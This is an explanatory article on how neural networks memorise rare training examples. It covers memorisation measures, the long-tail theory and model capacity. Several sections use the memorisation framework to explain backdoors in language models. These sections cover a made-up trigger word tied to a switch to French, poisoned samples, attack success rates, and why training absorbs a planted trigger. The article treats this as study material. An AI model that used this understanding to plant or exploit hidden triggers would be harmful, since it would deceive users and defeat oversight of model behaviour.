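# How Neural Networks Memorise Rare Training Examples, and How Repetition Ties a Trigger to a Behaviour

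## What counts as memorising a training example?

A model memorises a training example when it retains information about that example that it could not have learned from the rest of the data. Language models memorise phone numbers, source code, news articles and long passages from novels. The same process can tie a rare string to a behaviour. If the string appears repeatedly in training alongside one kind of output, such as a switch from English to French, the trained model may produce that output whenever it sees the string and behave normally otherwise. The string is called a trigger, and the learned link is called a backdoor. Privacy researchers, copyright lawyers and security engineers all study memorisation, but they do not all define it the same way.

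### Networks, tokens and transformers

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters or weights. Large language models have billions of them. The training program runs the network on a small batch of examples and computes a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are far from the right answers. It then works out how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. That list of slopes is the gradient, and the program moves every parameter a short way downhill:

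new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × average gradient over the batch

One such update is called a gradient step, and one full pass through the training data is an epoch. Learning a rule and storing a single example both lower the loss, and nothing in the formula separates the two.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In next-token prediction, a model uses the tokens so far to assign a probability to every token that could follow. In an example from *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018), a good model gives "lamb" a high probability after "Mary had a little" and "the" a low one. The probability of a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the tokens before it. Training lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that product, and so makes the training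 text more probable. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, so a passage with probability 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits. To generate text, a program picks a token, appends it and repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates that vector through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream, and attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers add their outputs to it. Attention heads move information between positions by adding a weighted mixture of information from earlier positions to the current one. MLP layers work on each position separately, multiplying the vector by one matrix, applying a simple nonlinear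 function and multiplying by another matrix. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into probabilities for the next token. To reproduce a stored passage, a transformer therefore needs attention heads to bring information about the identifying words in the passage's opening to the current position, and some component to turn that information into a higher probability for the right next token.

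### Four measures

The most direct way to find out what one example contributed is to train without it. For image classifiers, Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, use this definition of label memorisation:

mem(i) = Pr[correct on example i, trained with i] − Pr[correct on example i, trained without i]

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training, such as the starting values of the parameters. A clear photograph of a cat scores near 0, because the network can learn to label it correctly from the other cats. A cat labelled "truck" scores near 1 if the network fits it, since nothing else in the data would lead to that answer. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, applied the idea to text, measuring the share of a document's tokens that the model predicts correctly instead of whether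 it gives the correct label. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 models on random quarters of the documents and compared the models trained on a given document with those that were not. One news item in capitals scored 0.65, meaning that training on it raised accuracy on it by 65 percentage points. Notices about stock options, generated from a template, scored 0.04.

Feldman and Zhang calculate that estimating the score directly for 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs. They instead trained models on random subsets of the data and used the same runs to score every example, which still took 2,000 to 4,000 runs. The score also describes a training procedure, averaged over many runs, so nobody can compute it from a single finished model. And it is low for text so garbled that even models trained on it predict it badly.

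Testing for extractability requires only one model and a copy of its training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string as extractable with k tokens of context if it follows some k tokens in the training data and the model, prompted with those tokens, produces the string word for word under greedy decoding. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable.

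This test misses much of what a model has stored. In a sample weighted towards repeated text, 33% of sequences could be extracted from a six-billion-parameter model with 50 tokens of context, and 65% could be extracted from the same model with 450. The test also counts text that any competent model would complete. As a control, Carlini and colleagues gave the same openings to OpenAI's GPT-2, which had different training data. It completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences, common phrases and repetitions of a few tokens, compared with 40% for a model of similar size that had trained on the passages.

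Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, make this kind of control part of the definition. They argue that before calling a match extraction, researchers must run the same procedure on comparable text that the model cannot have stored, such as Wikipedia entries from after its training cut-off. The open model OLMo 2 32B reproduced ten-token endings for 7.54% of training passages, but the baseline for the newer entries was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction was ordinary predictability. With 50-token endings, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. Such a baseline also reveals text that a model stores but will rarely emit. In Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* had probabilities above anything in a later book by the same author, but only 12.3% of the novel would reliably come out verbatim within 100,000 attempts.

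Exposure takes a different route and plants the evidence. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues insert a canary, a random string in a known format, into the training data. After training they rank it by probability among all the strings that could have filled the same slot. Then:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary)

If the inserted text is "The random number is" followed by nine digits, there are 10⁹ candidates, and log₂ 10⁹ is about 29.9. If the trained model gives the inserted number a higher probability than every other candidate, its rank is 1, the logarithm of its rank is 0, and its exposure is 29.9 bits, the maximum. Rank 1,000 gives 19.9 bits, rank 500 million gives 1, and last place gives 0. Each additional bit halves the number of guesses that someone with access to the model would need. In the original experiment, the inserted number, 281265017,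 ranked first among the billion candidates. It was about fifteen times as probable as the second-ranked number, which differed from it in one digit.

The metric is still in use. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) applies it to models that predict people's movements, and takes an exposure of 0 to mean no memorisation. That threshold is a little too strict, because a canary that left no trace would land at a random rank, and half of all ranks give an exposure of 1 bit or more. A single reading of a bit or two is therefore noise. Exposure also has two larger limits. It works only for strings with a known set of alternatives, and it has a maximum value, so a canary that barely ranks first scores the same as one the model reproduces every time.

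The fourth measure counts stored information directly. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, define unintended memorisation as the number of bits by which the trained model shortens the description of an example, beyond what general knowledge of the subject already allows. A second model, the reference, stands in for general knowledge. Writing H for the length of the shortest description:

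unintended memorisation of x = H(x, given the reference) − H(x, given the reference and the trained model)

No procedure can compute the shortest description exactly, so Morris and colleagues estimate it from probabilities. A good compression scheme encodes text of probability p in −log₂ p bits. When both the trained model and the reference model are available, the scheme uses whichever gives the text the higher probability. The memorised amount is therefore log₂ of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's, or zero if the reference model's probability is equal or higher.

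A reference model with no information about the nine-digit canary needs 29.9 bits to encode it. If the trained model gives the number a probability of one half, it needs only 1 bit, so it holds 28.9 bits about the number. If it ranks the number first but gives it only a one-in-a-million chance, it holds about 10 bits. The exposure is 29.9 in both cases because the number ranks first. Morris and colleagues added up such amounts over random data to estimate a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-type models.

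This measure depends on the choice of reference model. For ordinary text, Morris and colleagues use a larger model whose training data includes all of the smaller model's. If the larger model has also stored a passage, the difference between the two models shrinks towards zero and the passage looks like general knowledge.

### Where the measures disagree

Morris and colleagues give the example of asking a model for 2¹⁰⁰, which has 31 digits. A model that can do the arithmetic will print them whether or not the question and answer were in its training data. If they were absent, the model had nothing to memorise, and even extractability excludes the case because it requires the string to be in the data. Someone who sees only the output may well conclude that the model memorised it. If the question and answer were present, extractability counts them as memorised, while label memorisation and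 compression both give a score near zero, since a competent model can get the answer without having trained on them.

Researchers disagree about how often this happens with real text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models, deleted every exact occurrence of the training sequences that the models completed verbatim, and trained again from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences. Some of these sequences had near-duplicates left in the data, some remained as shorter fragments, and others followed a pattern such as counting. Both Liu's group and Morris's take such results as a reason not to treat completion as proof. Cooper and colleagues reply that the remaining near-copies are effectively training data, and that comparison with a baseline accounts for text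 that is merely predictable. The experiment partly supports them, since the share fell to about 1% when Liu and colleagues also removed partial matches. A calibrated match is therefore good evidence for long passages, but completing a sum, or anything else that follows a rule, is not evidence until it has been compared with the baseline.

For licence texts, the measures differ in the opposite direction. Thousands of source files open with the same legal notice, and models reproduce it readily. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) searched for training passages that a one-billion-parameter model completes word for word, and licences and other boilerplate were prominent among them. But removing one file from the training set has little effect because the other copies remain, so label memorisation is close to zero. Among some 38,000 news articles with at least one near-duplicate, Zhang and colleagues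 found a correlation of −0.39 between the number of near-duplicates and the memorisation score. The compression measure is also low if the reference model has stored the same notice.

The disagreement is about whether an "example" is one file or the notice with all its copies. The model has memorised the notice, since removing every copy would make a great difference, but it has memorised nothing particular to any one file. Studies of repetition need the second definition because they examine how memorisation of a passage changes as the number of copies grows.

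The last hard case is a passage that the model reproduces with a word changed. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, compare GPT-4's output with a *New York Times* article about taxi medallions. The paragraphs are nearly identical, but the model drops the word "signature" before "yellow cabs" and elsewhere writes "medallions" where the newspaper has "cabs". A test that requires an exact match would not count this as memorisation. Cooper and Grimmelmann therefore define memorisation to include a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of a training example, and they treat it as a property of the model, regardless of what a given prompt produces.

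Greedy decoding makes the problem worse, because one early deviation can make the whole comparison fail. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence from *The Great Gatsby*. The most probable continuation it shows differs slightly from Fitzgerald's and has a probability of 0.148, while the exact text has 0.143. The greedy test therefore finds no extraction, although the model would produce the exact words about one time in seven. Adding a third near-match brings the probability of getting the passage in some recognisable form to at least 0.36. Other researchers set a similarity threshold instead. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) uses the overlap of short word sequences and the number of character edits. The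 altered word has little effect on label memorisation or compression. The first loses one token's worth of accuracy, and the second needs a few extra bits for that token but still saves bits on the others.

A model can memorise what a piece of code does without reproducing its text. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, had models complete functions from their training data, then ran each completion and its original on about ten varied inputs. They counted a function as functionally memorised if the completion behaved the same way as the original on at least 80% of the inputs, its text was substantially different, and a reference model without that training failed the same test. Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions qualified. Comparing the texts would not have identified these functions as memorised.

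### Memorisation and overfitting

A model can memorise training examples without overfitting, though people often treat the two as the same thing. A model overfits when its loss on the training data keeps falling while its loss on fresh data begins to rise. Both losses are averages over whole datasets, whereas memorisation concerns single examples, so a model can store a handful of strings among millions without visibly changing either average.

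Memorisation and overfitting also differ in timing. Carlini and colleagues tracked a canary's exposure while a small model trained on a sample of newspaper text. Exposure rose as the model improved and peaked at the tenth epoch, when loss on fresh text was lowest. The model then began to overfit, but exposure rose no further. Stopping training at the tenth epoch, the usual remedy for overfitting, would therefore have left memorisation at its peak. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also conclude in their literature survey, *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, that overfitting does not account for memorisation in large models. According to one explanation, the long-tail theory, a network must memorise rare examples to do well on new ones.

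### A stored passage and a trigger

In a trigger-behaviour pairing, the trigger is an input pattern, often a rare string, and the target behaviour is the output that training has paired with it. Training examples that contain both are called trigger examples, or poisoned samples in security papers. The rest of the training set is clean data. Suppose a made-up word appears in a few hundred training documents, each of which switches from English to French straight after it. The model has learned the pairing if it switches to French after that word. It has learned a backdoor if it also continues ordinary English text in English when the word is absent.

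The link between the made-up word and French counts as memorised information, because nothing in the data would connect the two without the trigger examples. In that respect, it resembles a memorised passage that opens with the made-up word. But a passage is a fixed string, and the test is whether the model produces the ending when given the opening. For the link, the model must instead respond correctly after contexts it has never seen, and the correct output is different each time.

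Stored passages can still be reproduced after some changes of context. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, put a related or an unrelated document in front of 50,000 passage openings and measured the probability of the original continuations in three models. The added text had a marked effect on which passages counted as extractable when the openings were 32 tokens long, and a much smaller effect at 128 tokens. Passages far above the extractability threshold almost never fell below it. Those close to it could cross in either direction, and more of them stopped being extractable than became so. In these trials, though, the model succeeds by producing the same words as it would without the added document. A model that switches to French has to use the context, continuing a recipe or a letter in French depending on which it was given.

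The two conditions can be set side by side:

passage: Pr(ending | opening) is high, for one opening and one ending

backdoor: Pr(target behaviour | context with trigger) is high and Pr(target behaviour | context alone) is low, across new contexts

Unlike the first condition, the second must hold across contexts, even when the target behaviour is a single fixed sentence. Researchers therefore test a backdoor on new inputs. The trigger success rate, called the attack success rate in security papers, is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the target behaviour. Testing inputs without the trigger is just as necessary. If the target behaviour is answering in French, for example, a model that always answered in French would have a perfect success rate but no backdoor.

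None of the four measures fits such a pairing without adjustment. Leaving out one trigger example changes little if hundreds of others teach the same link, as with the licence, so the comparison has to leave them all out. Extractability measures whether a model reproduces text from its training data, but a French version of a new recipe was never in that data. Exposure can show that the model gives one string a higher probability than the alternatives, but not that the string sets off a behaviour. Compression comes closest. On a new document with the trigger, a model that has learned the link needs fewer bits to encode the change of language, though it needs about as many for the French sentences themselves as any model that can write French. The memorised part of a backdoor may therefore be very small, just a link between a string and an ability that the model acquired from clean data.

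## Why do networks memorise rare examples at all?

An experiment from 2016 showed that the traditional textbook account of statistical learning fits neural networks poorly. Textbooks long treated storing single examples as a fault, and it looks like a waste of parameters because training is meant to make a model do well on new inputs. In their account, a model that is too simple to fit arbitrary data does about as well on new data as on its training data. Engineers therefore regularise a model, which means restraining it with methods such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights), so that it learns the pattern and leaves out the noise.

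### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one. One frog might be labelled "truck" and the next "ship", so there was no rule to learn. They then trained standard image classifiers without changing any settings. A small version of the Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the random labels but scored 9.78% on test images, about what guessing would give. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training but scored between 86% and 89% on test images.

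On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. With regularisation, it still fitted about 90%. Learning random labels took only a small constant factor longer than learning the true ones, and networks could also fit labels attached to images of pure noise.

A network that generalises and a network that has only memorised can therefore share the same design, size and training procedure. Theories that predict test error from a model's complexity have trouble explaining this. One standard measure of complexity, Rademacher complexity, is how well a class of models can fit random labels. It is close to its maximum for these networks, so the upper limit it places on test error is too loose to be useful. *Understanding deep learning* left this problem unsolved, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026)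 still starts from it.

Experiments with random labels show that networks can memorise, but they don't explain why networks would memorise real data, where there is a rule to learn. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) points out that networks do memorise real data, typically reaching 95–100% accuracy on the training set even when their test accuracy is only 50–80%. Feldman shows that the expected gap between training and test accuracy equals the average label memorisation score of the training examples. A network with 100% accuracy in training and 76% on new images therefore has an average score of about 0.24.

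### The long-tail argument

Feldman's explanation, the long-tail theory, starts from the fact that a class such as "bird" is a mixture of many subpopulations, like different species shown close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common, but so many are rare that together the rare ones make up a large part of the data. A learning algorithm is not told in advance how common each subpopulation is, and it cannot label one reliably until it has trained on at least one example from it.

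In a training set of n examples, some subpopulations will appear exactly once, and Feldman calls these examples singletons. Some singletons come from subpopulations that make up about 1/n of all data. Another member of such a group is quite likely to turn up in future, so memorising the label raises accuracy by about 1/n. Other singletons are outliers from groups so rare that nothing like them will appear again, and memorising them gains nothing. But how common a group is cannot be determined from a single example, so an algorithm that skips the outliers must also skip the useful singletons. If there are many useful singletons, the algorithm has to memorise both kinds to get close to the best possible accuracy.

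Feldman's theorem puts a price on each singleton that a model fails to fit:

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of singletons the model gets wrong

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a subpopulation, and the averages are over its possible frequencies. A subpopulation of frequency α appears exactly once with probability proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appeared exactly once. The full theorem adds similar terms for subpopulations that appeared twice, three times and so on.

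Suppose that a training set holds 10,000 animal photographs and that the subpopulations have these invented frequencies:

| Kind of subpopulation | Number of them | Frequency of each | Share of all photographs | Expected singletons | Error from getting them wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 50 | 1 in 100 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Uncommon | 4,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 40% | 1,472 | 14.7 points |
| Freak | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 million | 10% | 999 | 0.01 points |

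About 2,471 photographs are singletons, and 60% of them come from uncommon groups. The expected frequency of a singleton's group, τ₁, is therefore about 0.6 in 10,000. A model that gets every singleton wrong has an error about 15 percentage points above the minimum (2,471 × 0.00006). With only two classes, guessing would be right half the time, so the increase would be about 7 points. Leaving out the labels of the 999 freaks would increase the error by a hundredth of a point, but the learning algorithm has no list of which photographs are freaks.

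The conclusion depends on the middle row, the groups with frequencies near 1/n. Without such groups, a dataset could still contain many singletons, but not fitting them would barely increase the error. Feldman argues that real image and text data have such groups because their frequencies tend to follow a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 examples and 50,000 possible groups, about 17% of the examples are singletons and τ₁ is 0.47/n. In a problem with ten equally common classes, an algorithm that does not fit the singletons has an error about 7 points above the minimum of 15%.

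The argument extends to some wrong labels. If labels are usually right, the algorithm should fit the label of a mislabelled photograph that is the only member of its group, because that label is still the best available guess. If the group also contains many correctly labelled photographs, the algorithm can work out the right label from them, and memorising the wrong one may do harm.

An exact photograph is unlikely to recur, so the theorem applies to photographs only under the further assumption that learning one example's label changes the prediction for the rest of its group. Feldman calls this coupling and proves it for certain linear classifiers when the groups are sufficiently distinct. For deep networks he offers only an analogy, that their last layers behave somewhat like such classifiers. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether memorising an example improves predictions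 for similar ones.

### Removing the memorised examples

Feldman and Zhang ran that experiment on three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet. To score memorisation, they had trained each network on a random 70% of the data. They used the same networks to measure the influence of a training image on a test image, which is the difference in accuracy on the test image between networks trained with the training image and networks trained without it.

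About 32% of ImageNet training examples had a score of at least 0.3, and about 36% of CIFAR-100 examples scored above 0.25. MNIST, whose digits vary little, had far fewer high-scoring examples. Removing all the ImageNet examples that scored at least 0.3 and retraining lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the same number of examples chosen at random. The difference of 0.8 points is modest, but the high-scoring examples as a group helped accuracy more than average, even though they included mislabelled and barely recognisable pictures that, on the textbook account, a network should ignore.

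The influence estimates test the theory more directly. It predicts that memorising an example should improve accuracy on similar examples and on little else. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 points. On ImageNet they found 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test images, of which 1,298 were paired with only one training image. On CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 pairs, and removing the training images in those pairs lowered overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss.

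Some of this benefit comes from how people assembled the datasets. When the influence exceeded 40 points, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or shots from the same series, so memorising one helped the network recognise the other. But more than 80% of the pairs had a lower influence, and most of those were unrelated photographs of similar subjects.

The result also holds for text classifiers. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (Zheng and Jiang, 2022) used a score that takes less computation. It estimates from one trained model how much the prediction on an example would change if that example counted for slightly less in training. On a set of film reviews, removing the 30% most memorised examples lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%. The memorised reviews were unusual ones, such as a negative review that opens by praising the film's "tremendous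 promise". In a task about whether one sentence implies another, a highly memorised example required the model to treat a keyboard as a piano, a pairing that occurred only twice in the training data. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) found the same effect in image networks trained without labels, where removing the most memorised images hurt performance more than removing random ones, both in later classification and in estimating depth in a scene.

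A re-test in *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) points the other way. Removing the examples with the lowest memorisation scores hurt an image classifier more than removing the same share with the highest. This differs from a comparison with random removal, which leaves many typical members of every class, because removing the lowest scorers removes the most typical members first. A network could well need typical examples to learn common patterns and unusual examples to learn rare ones. Still, the result shows that memorised examples are not the most valuable part of every dataset.

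### Storing irrelevant details

Feldman's theorem is about memorising labels, but language models also retain details of their training examples, including phone numbers that don't help predict anything else. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) prove that, for some tasks, a model must retain such irrelevant details to be highly accurate.

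In one of their tasks, every example is a string of d bits from one of many clusters. Each cluster fixes the bits at a few positions, and the rest are random. Given a new string, the model must name its cluster. If the training set holds only one string from a cluster, the model can't tell which of its bits are fixed. It has to compare the new string with the whole of the old one, so it must store nearly all of the old string, including the irrelevant random bits. A second string from the same cluster would rule out about half of the irrelevant positions, because random bits differ half the time, and a third would rule out about half of the remainder.

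Their other task is closer to language modelling. Each subpopulation has its own reference string, and each training example is a prefix of that string, cut off at a random point and possibly with some bits flipped. The model must predict the next bit of a new prefix. Since the new prefix may end anywhere, any stored bit could be the answer. Even with no flipped bits, a model within one percentage point of the best possible error must store, on average, about 430 bits of information about a single example from a 1,000-bit string. When some bits are flipped, the model must also store the errors, because it cannot detect them.

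For both tasks, Brown and colleagues prove that every algorithm with close to the lowest achievable error satisfies

I(X; M | P) = Ω(nd)

X is the training set of n examples with d bits each, M is the trained model and P is the true distribution of the data. The left side is the number of bits that the model reveals about the training set to someone who already knows P. The right side means that this number is at least a constant fraction of nd, the size of the whole training set. The proof does not depend on neural networks or on how they train. Brown and colleagues also trained small networks on the cluster task and, using only the networks' outputs, recovered over 97% of the bits of the singletons on average.

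A model has less need to store irrelevant details as the amount of training data grows. If there are as many equally common clusters as training examples, about 37% of the clusters contribute exactly one example. With enough further data, almost no cluster contributes only one, and a much smaller model can perform the task by storing only the fixed bits. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) also links the need for memorisation to having a single relevant example. These results therefore do not imply that a model must store a text that appears thousands of times.

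### Is memorisation necessary?

Before Feldman's theory appeared, Arpit and colleagues had argued in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) that networks do not need to memorise to generalise well. They found forms of regularisation that made networks worse at fitting random labels but hardly changed their accuracy on real ones. Feldman replies that nearly all of those networks still fitted the real training labels almost perfectly but reached at most 78% accuracy on test data, so they were still memorising. He also cites differentially private training, which strictly limits how much any one example can change the model. On photographs of house numbers, it reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for ordinary training. This comparison is limited evidence that memorisation improves accuracy, because private training also adds random noise, which can lower accuracy by itself.

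Removal experiments have a weakness too, because they cannot show whether the network needed to memorise an example to use the information in it. An example gets a high score when the network cannot predict its label from the rest of the data, so it must carry information that the other examples lack. Removing the example also removes that information, whether or not memorisation was needed to use it. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, argue on similar grounds that the score measures generalisation. They add that, as with licence texts, the score misses memorised images that have a near-copy in the data. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2023) reports the same fault in the published scores.

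A better test is to keep all the data and stop the network from memorising it. Becker and colleagues gave every training image a second, random label and added an output layer trained to predict this label from the network's internal representation. Because the labels are random, the layer can only do this if the representation contains details that identify individual images. On ImageNet, it predicted the label correctly for about 70% of the images. They then penalised the rest of the network whenever the added layer was correct, which pushed the network towards features that many images share.

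The effect of suppressing memorisation depended on the amount of data. On the full ImageNet collection, it raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. On smaller portions of ImageNet and on CIFAR-100, it either failed to raise accuracy or lowered it. In a version of ImageNet with deliberately uneven classes, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images when the penalty was applied. Feldman's theory predicts this pattern, since memorisation should matter most where examples are scarce. However, part of the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-100 came from test images that duplicate training images.

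The gain on ImageNet does not prove that a network can do without memorisation either. The penalty acted on the last layer. Becker and colleagues attached extra layers further down the network to measure memorisation there, and found that it had increased in several earlier layers. When they penalised every layer, memorisation fell throughout the network, but the gain in accuracy disappeared.

*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) describes another test that doesn't remove any training data. Images of certain handwritten characters appeared only once in training, and the test images combined two of these characters. Strong weight decay prevented memorisation. In one network, it raised the training loss only from 0.0004 to 0.0245, but it raised the test loss from 0.18 to 2.87. Two other network designs also did much worse without memorisation, and a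 fourth failed with or without it. Memorised pieces can therefore help with inputs that resemble no single training example, but only if the network can combine them.

Memorisation can also do harm. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) examines data with a misleading shortcut. Suppose that most photographs of cows show grass. A network can learn "grass means cow" and memorise the few photographs of cows on beaches. Those rare photographs could have taught it what a cow looks like, but once it has memorised them, its training loss is close to zero and training no longer pushes it to learn this. It then fails on new photographs of cows on beaches.

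Together, the experiments support a conditional version of Feldman's claim. A network needs to memorise a rare example when the example's group will appear again, the training set has few other members of that group, and the network cannot learn a better rule. When data is plentiful or a shortcut is available, memorisation may be useless or harmful.

### From classifiers to language models

A language model is also a classifier, because it chooses the next token from a fixed vocabulary. If only one document in the training data names the river that runs through a small village, the model cannot infer the name from the other documents. It has to memorise the name or get later questions about the village wrong. In training, a random canary looks much the same as this kind of rare fact, although nobody will ever ask about it. Feldman's argument explains why a model that is good at rare facts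 would also retain useless strings.

The argument applies less well to word-for-word recall. To answer a question about the river, a model needs to remember the name but not the sentence that contained it. Brown and colleagues' result covers whole examples, but it assumes that the subpopulations are independent, so that nothing learned from one helps with another. They call this a significant simplification for language, where a model can predict much of a rare document from common ones. They expect weaker versions of the result to hold without this assumption.

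There is also less experimental evidence for large language models. Zheng and Jiang tested models that sort texts into a few categories. So did Becker and colleagues, who found that suppressing memorisation did not improve accuracy in classifying questions by topic. Neither group measured how well a model predicts new text. Image classifiers usually train on the same data many times until they fit nearly all of it, whereas a large language model may train on most documents only once or a few times and has too little capacity to store them all. Feldman's theorem still gives how much error each missed rare fact adds, but it does not predict which facts the model will store.

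Some evidence suggests that language models can use memorised material. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), models first memorised associations through an arbitrary linking token, and further training then gave the token a meaning. The models could extend that meaning to other memorised associations, even when the further training used only one association. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studies models that had memorised wrong answers to reasoning problems. Erasing the intermediate results that the models needed for correct answers also damaged their recall of the wrong ones. Memorisation in these models therefore relied on the mechanisms they used to generalise, which may make it hard to suppress one without harming the other.

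Feldman's reasoning also applies to a trigger. A made-up word that always comes before a switch to French looks, in the training data, like any other small subpopulation with a consistent label. If the word appears in 200 documents, its expected frequency is roughly 200/n, so the theorem implies that a model that ignored it would add far more to its expected error than by missing a single odd example. The theorem assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. This assumption fails for a planted trigger, because ordinary users never type the word and the model gains no accuracy from having learned it, but the training data contains no sign of this.

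## How much can a model memorise for its size?

Whether a network memorises a rare string depends partly on its capacity, which is the most information about its training data that it can store. Capacity is usually given in bits per parameter. A 16-bit parameter cannot hold more than 16 bits, and trained models store far less than that. Measurements range from under 1 bit per parameter to about 4, mostly because researchers counted different things and trained their models for different lengths of time.

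### Measuring capacity with random text

Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style transformers on random tokens to keep general knowledge of English out of the measurement. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048. This data contains no general patterns to learn, so a model that predicts its tokens better than chance must have stored something about those particular sequences.

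Random data also has a known information content. One token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits and one sequence carries 704 bits, so for N sequences:

stored bits = 704 × N − bits needed to encode the N sequences with the trained model

The last term is the model's loss in bits, added up over the dataset. This is the compression measure of memorisation, with pure chance as the reference model.

Morris and colleagues trained each model on datasets of increasing size, for a million steps of 2,048 sequences each. The models had one to eight layers and at most about 20 million parameters. A model stored all of a small dataset. As the dataset grew, the stored amount rose until it reached the model's capacity, after which more random text did not increase it. An eight-layer model with 6.86 million parameters had a capacity of 25.1 million bits, or 3.65 bits per parameter, equivalent to about 35,700 complete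 sequences. Across all the models, capacity rose almost linearly with the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

Doubling the size of each parameter from 16 bits (bfloat16) to 32 bits (float32) increased the mean amount memorised by only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Individual bfloat16 models ranged from 2.86 to 3.94, so 3.6 is only a typical value.

It is also a lower bound, because gradient descent may not find the most compact way to store the data. Training time also matters. In one comparison, a model trained on eight million sequences stored only a little over half as much as the same model did when trained on smaller datasets. Over a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, the model would have seen each of the eight million sequences only about 256 times. Morris and colleagues expect that longer training would have brought the total closer to capacity.

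### When the data exceed capacity

The same group then switched to real text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, cut into 64-token sequences with all duplicates removed. Models trained on very small sets could complete every training sequence from its first 32 tokens. As the training sets grew, unintended memorisation, measured against a stronger reference model, rose at first, then fell once the data exceeded the models' capacity. At that point the models also began to predict fresh text better.

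A plausible reason is that memorising a passage lowers the loss only on that passage, whereas learning a rule of grammar lowers it on all of them. A model with room to store every passage can do without the rule. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without enough room has to share information between examples, and that this sharing produces generalisation. They use this to explain double descent, a pattern in which a model's error on fresh data rises as the training set approaches a certain size, then falls again beyond it. In their experiments, the error began to fall again when the information in the dataset began to exceed the model's capacity.

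As the dataset grew, the share of training sequences that the models could complete levelled off above zero, at almost exactly the rate for sequences they had never trained on. So when the deduplicated text far exceeded the models' capacity, they completed sequences because the text was predictable, not because they had memorised it. This result does not cover passages with many copies, since duplicates were removed for the experiment.

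Morris and colleagues also tried membership inference, which uses the loss on a text to estimate whether the text was in the training data. In some of these experiments, the test scored 0.97 out of 1 even though the models could not complete a single training sequence. The score depended on the ratio of model capacity to dataset size. From their small models, they predicted that the test would score 0.95 on a GPT-2 model with 1.56 billion parameters trained on 19 million sequences, and 0.55, close to guessing, if the model were trained on 171 million. The observed scores were 0.96 and 0.55. This is indirect evidence that the capacity figure applies to models much larger than the ones used to measure it. The formula predicts that the test cannot do better than guessing on an average passage when a model has 100 or more training tokens per parameter, as current models do.

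### Facts, labels and adapters

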